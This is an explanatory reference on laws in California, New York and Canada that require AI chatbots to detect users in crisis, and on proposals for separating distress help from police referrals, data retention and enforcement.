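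People who suffer an injury because a company broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives companies a reason to set a low threshold. In the first worked example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 caught 20 more distressed people and wrongly flagged 396 others. If all 20 could otherwise have sued for the minimum, the lower threshold would save the company $20,000, and the 396 unneeded helpline notices would cost it almost nothing. The real incentive is weaker because most people a detector misses couldn't prove an injury.

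### New York requires reasonable efforts

New York's law is shorter and addresses detection more directly. The New York Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars companies from providing an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring the user to a crisis service such as the 988 line. Mitrani explains in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

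The "reasonable efforts" standard allows for mistakes, as any workable detection law must. But the section doesn't require companies to report how many mistakes they make, or even how many referrals they make. The attorney general would probably have to investigate a company to find out whether its efforts were reasonable.

A bill introduced in the New York Assembly (2025) in March 2025 would have required a protocol for users who expressed possible physical or financial harm to others, as well as suicide and self-harm. The enacted section covers only suicide and self-harm, so a company can comply with a detector that does not look for threats. The flags are therefore less useful to the police, and companies have less reason to combine the search for people to help with a search for people to report.

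### Canada would add violence

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would give chatbot companies a "duty to act responsibly", which includes reducing the risk that a chatbot encourages suicide or violence, poses as a licensed professional, or uses emotional attachment to draw users away from other people. The bill would also ban many under-16s from social media, and this proposal has dominated the debate about it.

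Under Section 51, a chatbot must "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" when the user expresses suicidal ideation, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. It must then direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a person is available at that moment.

The bill does not define "interrupt", so a banner before the next reply might qualify, or the chatbot might have to stop the conversation. Stopping could cut someone off mid-crisis, as ChatGPT's planned automatic endings might. Wrongly flagging a user would also do more harm than in California, because it would interrupt the conversation as well as show an unneeded phone number. The bill does not require social media companies to take measures that unreasonably limit users' expression, but its chatbot sections contain no such protection.

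Section 51 requires detection in practice, because a chatbot can't interrupt a conversation about suicide unless something has detected it. Section 12 doesn't remove this requirement. It provides that nothing in the act requires companies to search proactively for "harmful content", but the bill defines that term as seven categories, such as child sexual abuse material and content that incites violence, and a user's own suicidal thoughts are not among them.

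The duty could apply to most of the big chatbots. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) points out in *Everything All At Once* that the bill covers systems "capable" of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, whatever their purpose. He thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all qualify. The cabinet would still have to set the number of users at which the rules apply, and could exempt systems that serve only certain purposes.

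### Guidance on calling the police

After Tumbler Ridge, the government faced pressure to make companies report dangerous users. Geist had opposed this because he thought it would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. He approves of the bill's alternative, requiring companies to disclose their policies. A chatbot company would have to publish a digital safety plan describing the "criteria and processes, if any" that it uses to decide when to notify the police. The plan would also give the number of notifications and name each police force that received one.

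The words "if any" mean a company could have no criteria. But the bill would also create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and require it to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The guidelines would have to cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This standard is looser than OpenAI's because it does not require the danger to be imminent. Guidelines that closely followed the bill's wording might well have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations eight months before the attack.

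The guidelines would not be binding, as a reporting duty would. But a company that ignored them before an attack would have trouble persuading a court that it had been careful, so many companies would probably treat them as binding. According to Geist, a later review of the act must also recommend whether to make reporting compulsory.

The guidelines concern only harm to others, so they would give companies no reason to report a user who is suicidal but threatens nobody else. Before issuing them, the Commission would have to consult the RCMP and Canada's Privacy Commissioner, and it would have to explain any decision to reject the Privacy Commissioner's recommendations.

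### Who wants the bill changed

By 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Even if the bill passes, the crisis duty may be years away. A Conservative MP quoted in Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) said the government itself estimated that appointing the regulator and issuing its rules would take 12 to 18 months or more.

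Safety advocates have given the bill qualified support. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, calls it an important first step if the regulations are good, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes how OpenMedia, a digital rights group, asked the committee to make the regulator more independent and to include protections for users' rights in the safety plans.

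The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a civil liberties group, is much more hostile. An article on its website, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that a system can't find every prohibited conversation without examining a vast number of lawful ones, and that people will therefore avoid subjects such as crime and mental health. The first point is true of any detector. The second is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect for chatbots. The article also suggests that the RCMP could count as a crisis service under section 51. That seems unlikely to matter much, because the section directs the user to the service and doesn't send it the conversation.

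The Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has said that the bill can coexist with a Senate bill on pornography, according to Collins (2026), in *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill*. His comment concerned children's access to pornography, not crisis detection. Bill C-36, a separate proposal, would affect flagged users more because it would transfer enforcement of privacy law for businesses from his office to the Digital Safety Commission. David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, discusses the risks in Law Bytes' *Episode 275*. If C-34 and C-36 both passed, the commission would penalize companies for missing people in crisis and also decide whether companies kept too much data about those people. It could balance detection and privacy better than separate regulators could, but it would face strong pressure to favor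 detection after a publicized death.

### How a duty to detect creates records

None of these laws requires companies to compile a list of suicidal users. A company could score a message, show a helpline and discard the score, and in California it could keep just an anonymous count of how often it did this. But a company that may have to defend itself has reasons to keep more. If a family sues in California after a user's death, the company will want to prove that it showed that user a helpline, which an anonymous count can't do. In New York, it will want evidence that its protocol worked. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that companies may retain sensitive mental health information in ways that conflict with their privacy obligations.

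Section 25 of Bill C-34 would require companies to keep all records needed to determine whether they are complying, subject to regulations that don't exist yet. The regulator could start penalty proceedings up to three years after learning of a violation, and the maximum penalty would be C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. A cautious company would therefore keep its crisis flags for years.

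Under the bill, a company may not use personal information from an age check for any other purpose, and must destroy it once the check is complete. The bill has no equivalent rule for crisis flags, which reveal far more about a person than their age does. Its crisis provisions would not stop a company from using a flag to review an account or refuse a user a subscription, though general privacy law might.

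The safeguards for conversations that reach the regulator are also uneven. The bill treats a transcript as confidential only if the company has agreed with the user to keep it so. Confidential transcripts are generally kept out of court unless the regulator discloses them, which it can do if it considers this to be in the public interest.

A detection law could easily restrict how companies reuse the data they collect. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots prohibits companies from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties, with limited exceptions. But it applies only to mental health chatbots, and many people confide in general assistants instead.

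### What a mandatory protocol can improve

The companies with the biggest chatbots already scan conversations without any law requiring it. For their users, a legal duty adds little surveillance. It could also replace an unpublished policy that the company can change at any time with one that a court or regulator can enforce. The duty would change more at small companion apps that do nothing when a user mentions suicide. Those apps would have to start scanning, so their users would be shown a helpline but have less privacy.

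A published protocol also limits a company's discretion. If a company says that a flag leads only to a helpline and then uses it to ban people, regulators can accuse it of deception, as the FTC did with BetterHelp. But the California and New York laws only require a company to describe or provide the help, not to disclose the other uses of a flag, which a worried user most needs to know about.

Canada's bill would require more disclosure about police referrals. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to tell the regulator which police forces they notified and under what circumstances. The public version of the plan would leave out the circumstances to avoid damaging investigations. The bill does not require companies to find out what the police discovered, so even the regulator might not learn how many referrals were mistakes.

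None of the three measures requires a company to publish its detector's false positive rate or the share of suicidal users it misses. The Canadian bill requires companies to assess in their safety plans how well they prevent harmful replies and behavior, but it does not clearly require the same for crisis detection, though regulations could add this. The regulator could also order companies to give accredited researchers access to some of the data behind their plans, which may be the best chance of getting independent error rates. The argument that legal duties will make error rates public does not yet hold for these measures, though a few added clauses could require publication.

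### One conversation under each law

Suppose the person who wrote about their brother adds, "Some nights I don't want to wake up. I hope he doesn't either." The first sentence expresses suicidal thoughts. The second expresses a hostile wish about the brother but no intention to hurt him.

California's SB 243 requires a chatbot to refer a user in crisis to a crisis service. The company includes the referral in a yearly total it reports to the state, without identifying the user. The user can read the company's protocol beforehand and might be able to sue if the referral never appeared and they came to harm. But the company could also show the flag that triggered the referral to staff who review accounts, and SB 243 neither prevents this nor requires the company to tell the user.

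In New York, the user would get much the same referral, without the yearly count. The law would not require the company to look for the threat in the second sentence. If the company looked anyway, it could decide what to do about the threat, as it could before the law.

Canada's bill would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation because of the first sentence. The second probably wouldn't trigger this duty by itself, since the bill covers suicidal thoughts but requires an intention in cases of violence. A detector may not make that distinction reliably, and a company facing large penalties would have little reason to risk missing a case.

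A Canadian reviewer would then have to decide whether the second sentence gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk to the brother. These two messages alone should not meet that standard. But a reviewer who remembers Tumbler Ridge might report the user as a precaution, especially if the interruption had ended the chat before the chatbot could ask what the user meant. The company would have to disclose the referral in its plan. That is more protection than the user has now, but it would come only after the police had their name. Even if the reviewer dismissed the case, the company would still have a legal reason to keep a record that the user had once sounded suicidal and possibly dangerous.

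## Proposals for separating help from enforcement

The detection laws in California and New York let a company use a distress flag against the user it was meant to help, so any separation between help and enforcement has to come from companies' own designs or from new law. The strongest objection is that separating the two achieves nothing, because companies already store the conversations and courts can already demand them.

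### What a score adds to stored text

Plenty of evidence supports the objection that courts and police can obtain chat logs even if a company never scores users' messages. In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymized chat logs to newspapers suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. Police often don't need the company's help, because most suspects agree to let officers search their phones. Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri, agreed to a search, and officers found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had smashed up cars. They could have found this even if OpenAI had never scored his messages.

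But the police already suspected Schaefer, and a score matters more when investigators don't know whom to look for. Reading 20 million conversations at a minute each would take one person more than 160 working years. If the company had ranked them by risk, the same person could read the top 200 in an afternoon. This advantage is shrinking because anyone who holds the text can run a new detector on it. Still, courts usually order companies to hand over existing records, such as a stored ranking, rather than create new ones.

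A score can also be kept longer than the text it rates. When Anthropic's systems flag a chat for violating its usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* For five years after the text is deleted, a file could show that someone's message scored high for violence, and nobody could check whether the message was a song lyric. The page does not specify how long Anthropic keeps distress flags.

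A flag may make a company liable because it shows that the company knew about a threat. If the company did nothing, it has to explain why, and it can't argue that it didn't know, as it could if the messages had sat unread in an archive. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects more lawsuits over "what responsibility to report looks like", according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

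The objection is therefore only partly right. Rules about scores can't protect a user whose full conversation is stored, but a detector does add something.

### Keeping the score inside the conversation

The simplest proposal is to use a distress score to adapt the reply or show a helpline, then discard the score. Without stored scores, there would be no ranking to hand over and no file to reopen later.

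Meta's Incognito Chat, a private mode for its chatbot, is similar (Meta, 2026). Meta says that nobody, including its own staff, can read these conversations, and that it doesn't save them. The safety measures therefore have to work within the chat. According to Good Morning America, Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the chatbot will steer users toward helpful information if it can, then refuse to answer, and eventually "just stop interacting with the user completely". That last step could leave someone in despair without a reply.

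A company that discards every score can't review individual cases to see whom it missed, and it gives up evidence it might want if a family sued. The design could also fail without anyone noticing. If an engineer saved the scores for a week to fix a bug, the company would have the record it had promised not to keep, so outsiders would need to inspect its logs as well as its policy.

### Separate detectors, teams and logs

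A company that keeps some flags could run one probe for despair and another for violence, store their results separately, and block the staff who ban accounts from seeing the despair results. An engineer could then no longer turn a helpline flag into a moderation case with a few lines of code. The second probe would cost very little, though the company would also have to pay for a second team of trained reviewers.

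The arrangement also depends on the company's written promises, which can conflict. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 public documents from six American AI companies. OpenAI's April 2026 notice describes police referrals for imminent and credible risks to other people. Its September 2026 privacy policy lets it share data with governments for much broader reasons, including to protect its own property. If the notice takes priority, OpenAI is the only one of the six that limits referrals to physical danger; otherwise, none does. No company stated which kind of document prevails.

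Cheon and colleagues propose that companies state in the broad policy that referrals follow the narrow criteria. A promise to keep despair flags away from moderators should also go in that policy, because a user who has read only a reassuring help page won't know about exceptions stated elsewhere.

### Deleting flags sooner

EFF, the digital rights group, wants companies to store less data because the police and private litigants eventually ask for whatever exists. Google's experience supports this. After Google began complying with warrants for the location data of everyone near a crime scene, such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. Pfefferkorn recounts that Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply.

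But a court can suspend a deletion schedule. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until October. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the order didn't affect business customers whose prompts OpenAI never stored. Not storing a score is therefore safer than promising to delete it after 30 days.

Anthropic argues for keeping data longer. It requires 30 days of storage from businesses that use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic admitted that this would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Despair can also build up over weeks, so discarding every sign of it makes it harder to detect. But this is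 a better argument for letting the chatbot remember a user's bad week than for letting staff see a score from seven years ago.

Early deletion can also hurt the user, who may need the text to prove that a flag was wrong. A reasonable rule would be to delete a score no later than the text it describes, and to keep both if the user appeals.

### Systems the company can't read

OpenAI is trying to detect misuse without reading its customers' text. Its Private Safety Processing system, previewed in August 2026, looks for patterns across a business customer's requests and sends OpenAI a signal that identifies the type of activity. The prompts and replies stay on the customer's systems, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys the customer controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT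 plans.

CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* explains that OpenAI can use a signal to decide on enforcement, but customers have to share relevant information if they want to appeal. These rules would be a poor template for handling distress, because a novelist who appealed would have to hand over her suicide scene to prove that it was fiction.

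A detector on the user's own phone could show a helpline without sending the company any information. It would have to be a small text classifier, since a probe needs the activations of the chatbot's model, which normally runs on the company's servers. But a later update could make the phone report the results. Cheon and colleagues cite security researchers who warned in 2021 that scanning phones for child abuse images would create serious privacy risks.

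Meta's staff can't read conversations in Incognito Chat. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, sees it as the first mass-market chatbot mode that enforces confidentiality by design rather than by promise. Conversations that the company can't read are hard to refer to the police, demand in court or steal. But Christakis points out that a company can't step in to prevent harm if it can't see the conversation. Meta's alerts to parents, for example, depend on a person checking each flagged chat, so a distressed teenager could presumably avoid them by switching to Incognito Chat. If the teenager died, the parents might never learn what the chatbot had said.

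Users also need a way to verify that the company can't read their chats. Meta relies partly on public logs that outsiders can check. In May, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of these logs and found 30 still in their initial state and 10 that nobody had set up, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. This casts doubt on the logs as an outside check, but it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

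### Notice, appeals and choice

None of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied states that it tells users after reporting them to the police. Five of them have a policy of telling users about government requests for data, and Google promises to give notice once it learns that an emergency has passed. Cheon and colleagues recommend the same for referrals, with a written reason for any delay or omission. Delay is necessary because immediate notice could warn someone who is about to attack. But a wrongly reported user may then first hear about the referral from a police officer, when an appeal to the company is of little use.

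It is much easier to notify users about care flags than about enforcement flags. A helpline banner could include a line such as "This message is automatic, and no one at the company has seen your chat." The company could display that line only if it were true, and users could hold the company to a specific claim.

Users could also choose in advance what a distress flag can trigger. One person might allow only a gentler reply, another a message to a friend, as with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, and another a call from a crisis counselor. These tiers would prevent many unwanted interventions. Like Trusted Contact, they would not help people who never set them up, and a company could undermine them by making the most intrusive tier the default. They also can't cover threats to others, because the person in danger has no say in the user's settings.

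### Audits with published error rates

Christakis finds that the criteria, volumes and error rates of police referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public. An outside auditor could check a sample of flags and publish how many were correct, with separate figures for despair and violence. The auditor could also count how often information passed between the help and enforcement teams, which would show whether they were really separate. OpenAI could include these figures in its promised Community Safety Report.

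Missed cases are much harder to count. In the earlier example of a detector for suicidal planning, 0.15% of users show signs of it and the detector misses a tenth of them. An auditor would have to check about 660,000 unflagged users to find 100 missed cases. If one user in a million were planning an attack, and the detector again missed a tenth, the auditor would find about one missed attacker for every ten million unflagged users. Auditors would do better to focus on cases that scored just below the threshold and to run their own test conversations, though neither method would give an exact error rate.

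Auditing also reduces privacy, because more people read the conversations. Two ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI, alleging that outside companies reviewed millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Auditors should work on the company's premises from a small sample of conversations with names removed.

### A legal privilege for AI conversations

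In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wants conversations with AI to have the same privilege as conversations with a doctor or lawyer, which courts generally can't force people to reveal.

Courts have not created a legal privilege for conversations with chatbots. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, asked Claude about his defense. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use the chats because Claude is not a lawyer. On the same day, a judge in Michigan let a woman who was representing herself withhold her ChatGPT conversations from her former employer, according to *Your Chats Can Be Used Against You Warn AI Lawyers*. The Michigan judge protected the conversations as her own preparation for the case, which wouldn't cover someone confiding in a chatbot.

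A privilege for chatbot conversations would help most against outsiders, such as a spouse in a divorce or an employer in a lawsuit. It might not have helped R.K.C., a teenager who sued social media companies over harm to his mental health, because courts often make exceptions to the therapist's privilege when patients sue over their own mental health. The defense put his ChatGPT conversations on the public record. His lawyer, Mike Morgan, said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things "he may not say to a therapist, a parent, or a friend".

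Altman's proposal would do little to separate help from enforcement, because it doesn't restrict the company's own decisions. Automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and human reviewers would see threats to someone's life or plans to harm others. OpenAI took a much less protective position in court in August 2026, when it argued that a user's privacy claims failed because she had agreed to terms stating that her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Barczentewicz's *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* suggests that AI companies may first need to show that they act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must.

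A legal privilege could protect companies more than users. Families who sue over a suicide or a shooting need the logs to prove what a chatbot said. Any privilege should therefore belong to the user, and to their estate after death, so that a company can't use it to hide its mistakes.

Cheon and colleagues propose a narrower protection that fits police referrals better. Federal law generally prevents prosecutors from using addiction treatment records against a patient without the patient's consent or a court order. Under a similar rule for AI conversations, the police could act on a referral to prevent harm, but a judge would have to approve using the conversation to punish the user for what they typed. At a hearing, the judge could check whether the user had done anything beyond typing. The Florida woman who threatened a sheriff's office in her chats with Claude would have had such a hearing.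 The rule's main weakness is that it wouldn't protect users until after the police visit, and possibly after an arrest.

### Sending a crisis team instead

A company could also change who receives its most serious distress flags. Cheon and colleagues recommend sending cases of self-harm to crisis support or emergency services rather than the police. They note that suicide is not a crime in most countries, and cite interviews in which patients said they hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians partly because they feared coercion. They recommend this rather than require it because American health privacy law allows doctors to tell the police about a patient's risk of self-harm.

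A case in Psychiatric Times (2025) shows why the choice of responder matters. A 35-year-old man with severe mental illness came to believe that someone had "killed" his chatbot companion. He attacked his mother when she tried to intervene, and police shot him. A mental health team might have calmed him before the attack, but once he was violent, an unarmed team may not have been able to protect his mother.

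Many places have no mobile crisis team, or none at night, and a company may know only roughly where a user is. Crisis workers also call the police when they think someone is about to die. Connecting users to licensed professionals through ChatGPT, which OpenAI considered in 2025, may be the most practical option, because a counselor can question the user, while a police dispatcher has only the company's summary.

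### The case against strict separation

Despair and violence sometimes occur together, as they did in Darren Zhou's messages. According to Waldvogel and De Vynck, the Brazilian farmer said he wanted to hire someone to kill both him and his eight-year-old son. If a counselor helping a suicidal father learned of such a plan and company rules kept her from telling anyone, the separation could lead to the child's death. Families from Tumbler Ridge accuse OpenAI of failing to act on danger it had already detected, and a strict rule against sharing would cause more such failures.

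This is a good argument for a narrow exception. Staff who handle distress should be able to tell the violence team about a serious threat against another person, including its wording, but not the user's distress score or history of suicidal thoughts. The violence team should be able to share information more freely with the distress staff, so that users it reviews can still get help.

A company that avoids looking for danger can miss deaths it might have prevented. But it can look for distress without telling its enforcement staff what it finds. Privacy advocates may also want to hold companies responsible. EPIC, an American privacy group, supports a New Jersey bill that would combine strong privacy safeguards for chatbots with a right to sue when they cause harm.

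### One message from flag to deletion

Suppose a company combines the best of these proposals, and a user types the message about the brother from the start of this reference. One detector scores it 0.83 for despair, above its threshold of 0.7. A separate detector scores it 0.4 for violence, below its threshold of 0.95. The table shows what happens to this message and what would happen if a later one set off the violence detector.

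| Step | What exists | Who can see it | What a subpoena or warrant could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Two scores, for a few seconds | No person | The conversation, but no scores |
| Help | A helpline, a question about suicide, and one more in an anonymous daily total | The user sees the help, and staff see the total | The conversation and the total |
| Violence flag, if a later message triggers one | A case file with the violence score and both sides of the exchange | Two reviewers on the violence team | The whole case file |
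| Police referral, if both reviewers agree | A copy of the relevant exchange | The police, and a crisis team where there is one | The company's file and the police copy |
| Notice and appeal, once the danger has passed | The case file and the user's objection | The user and a reviewer who had no part in the decision | The case file and the objection |
| Deletion, 30 days after a dismissal or once any appeal or court case ends | The anonymous total | Staff and outside auditors | The total, any police copy, and any conversation still in storage |

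The original message stops at the second step. The chatbot asks whether the user is thinking of suicide and what they want to happen to their brother, and no employee sees a score. If the user writes on Wednesday that they are driving to the brother's house with a gun, the violence detector opens a case file. Monday's despair score no longer exists by then, but the reviewers don't need it because they can justify a referral from Wednesday's message alone.

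It is unclear how easily investigators could get the violence score while the file exists. Federal law counts information about a message's meaning as part of its contents, as Pfefferkorn points out, so investigators might need a warrant for the score as well as for the text. But they could argue that the score is the company's own business record and demand it without a warrant.

The conversation itself remains the weak point. As long as the user keeps it, a spouse's lawyer can demand it from the user in a divorce, and the company can scan it again with a new detector. The user can delete it, but deletion isn't immediate. Anthropic, for instance, takes up to 30 days to remove a deleted chat from its storage systems, or longer if the law requires.
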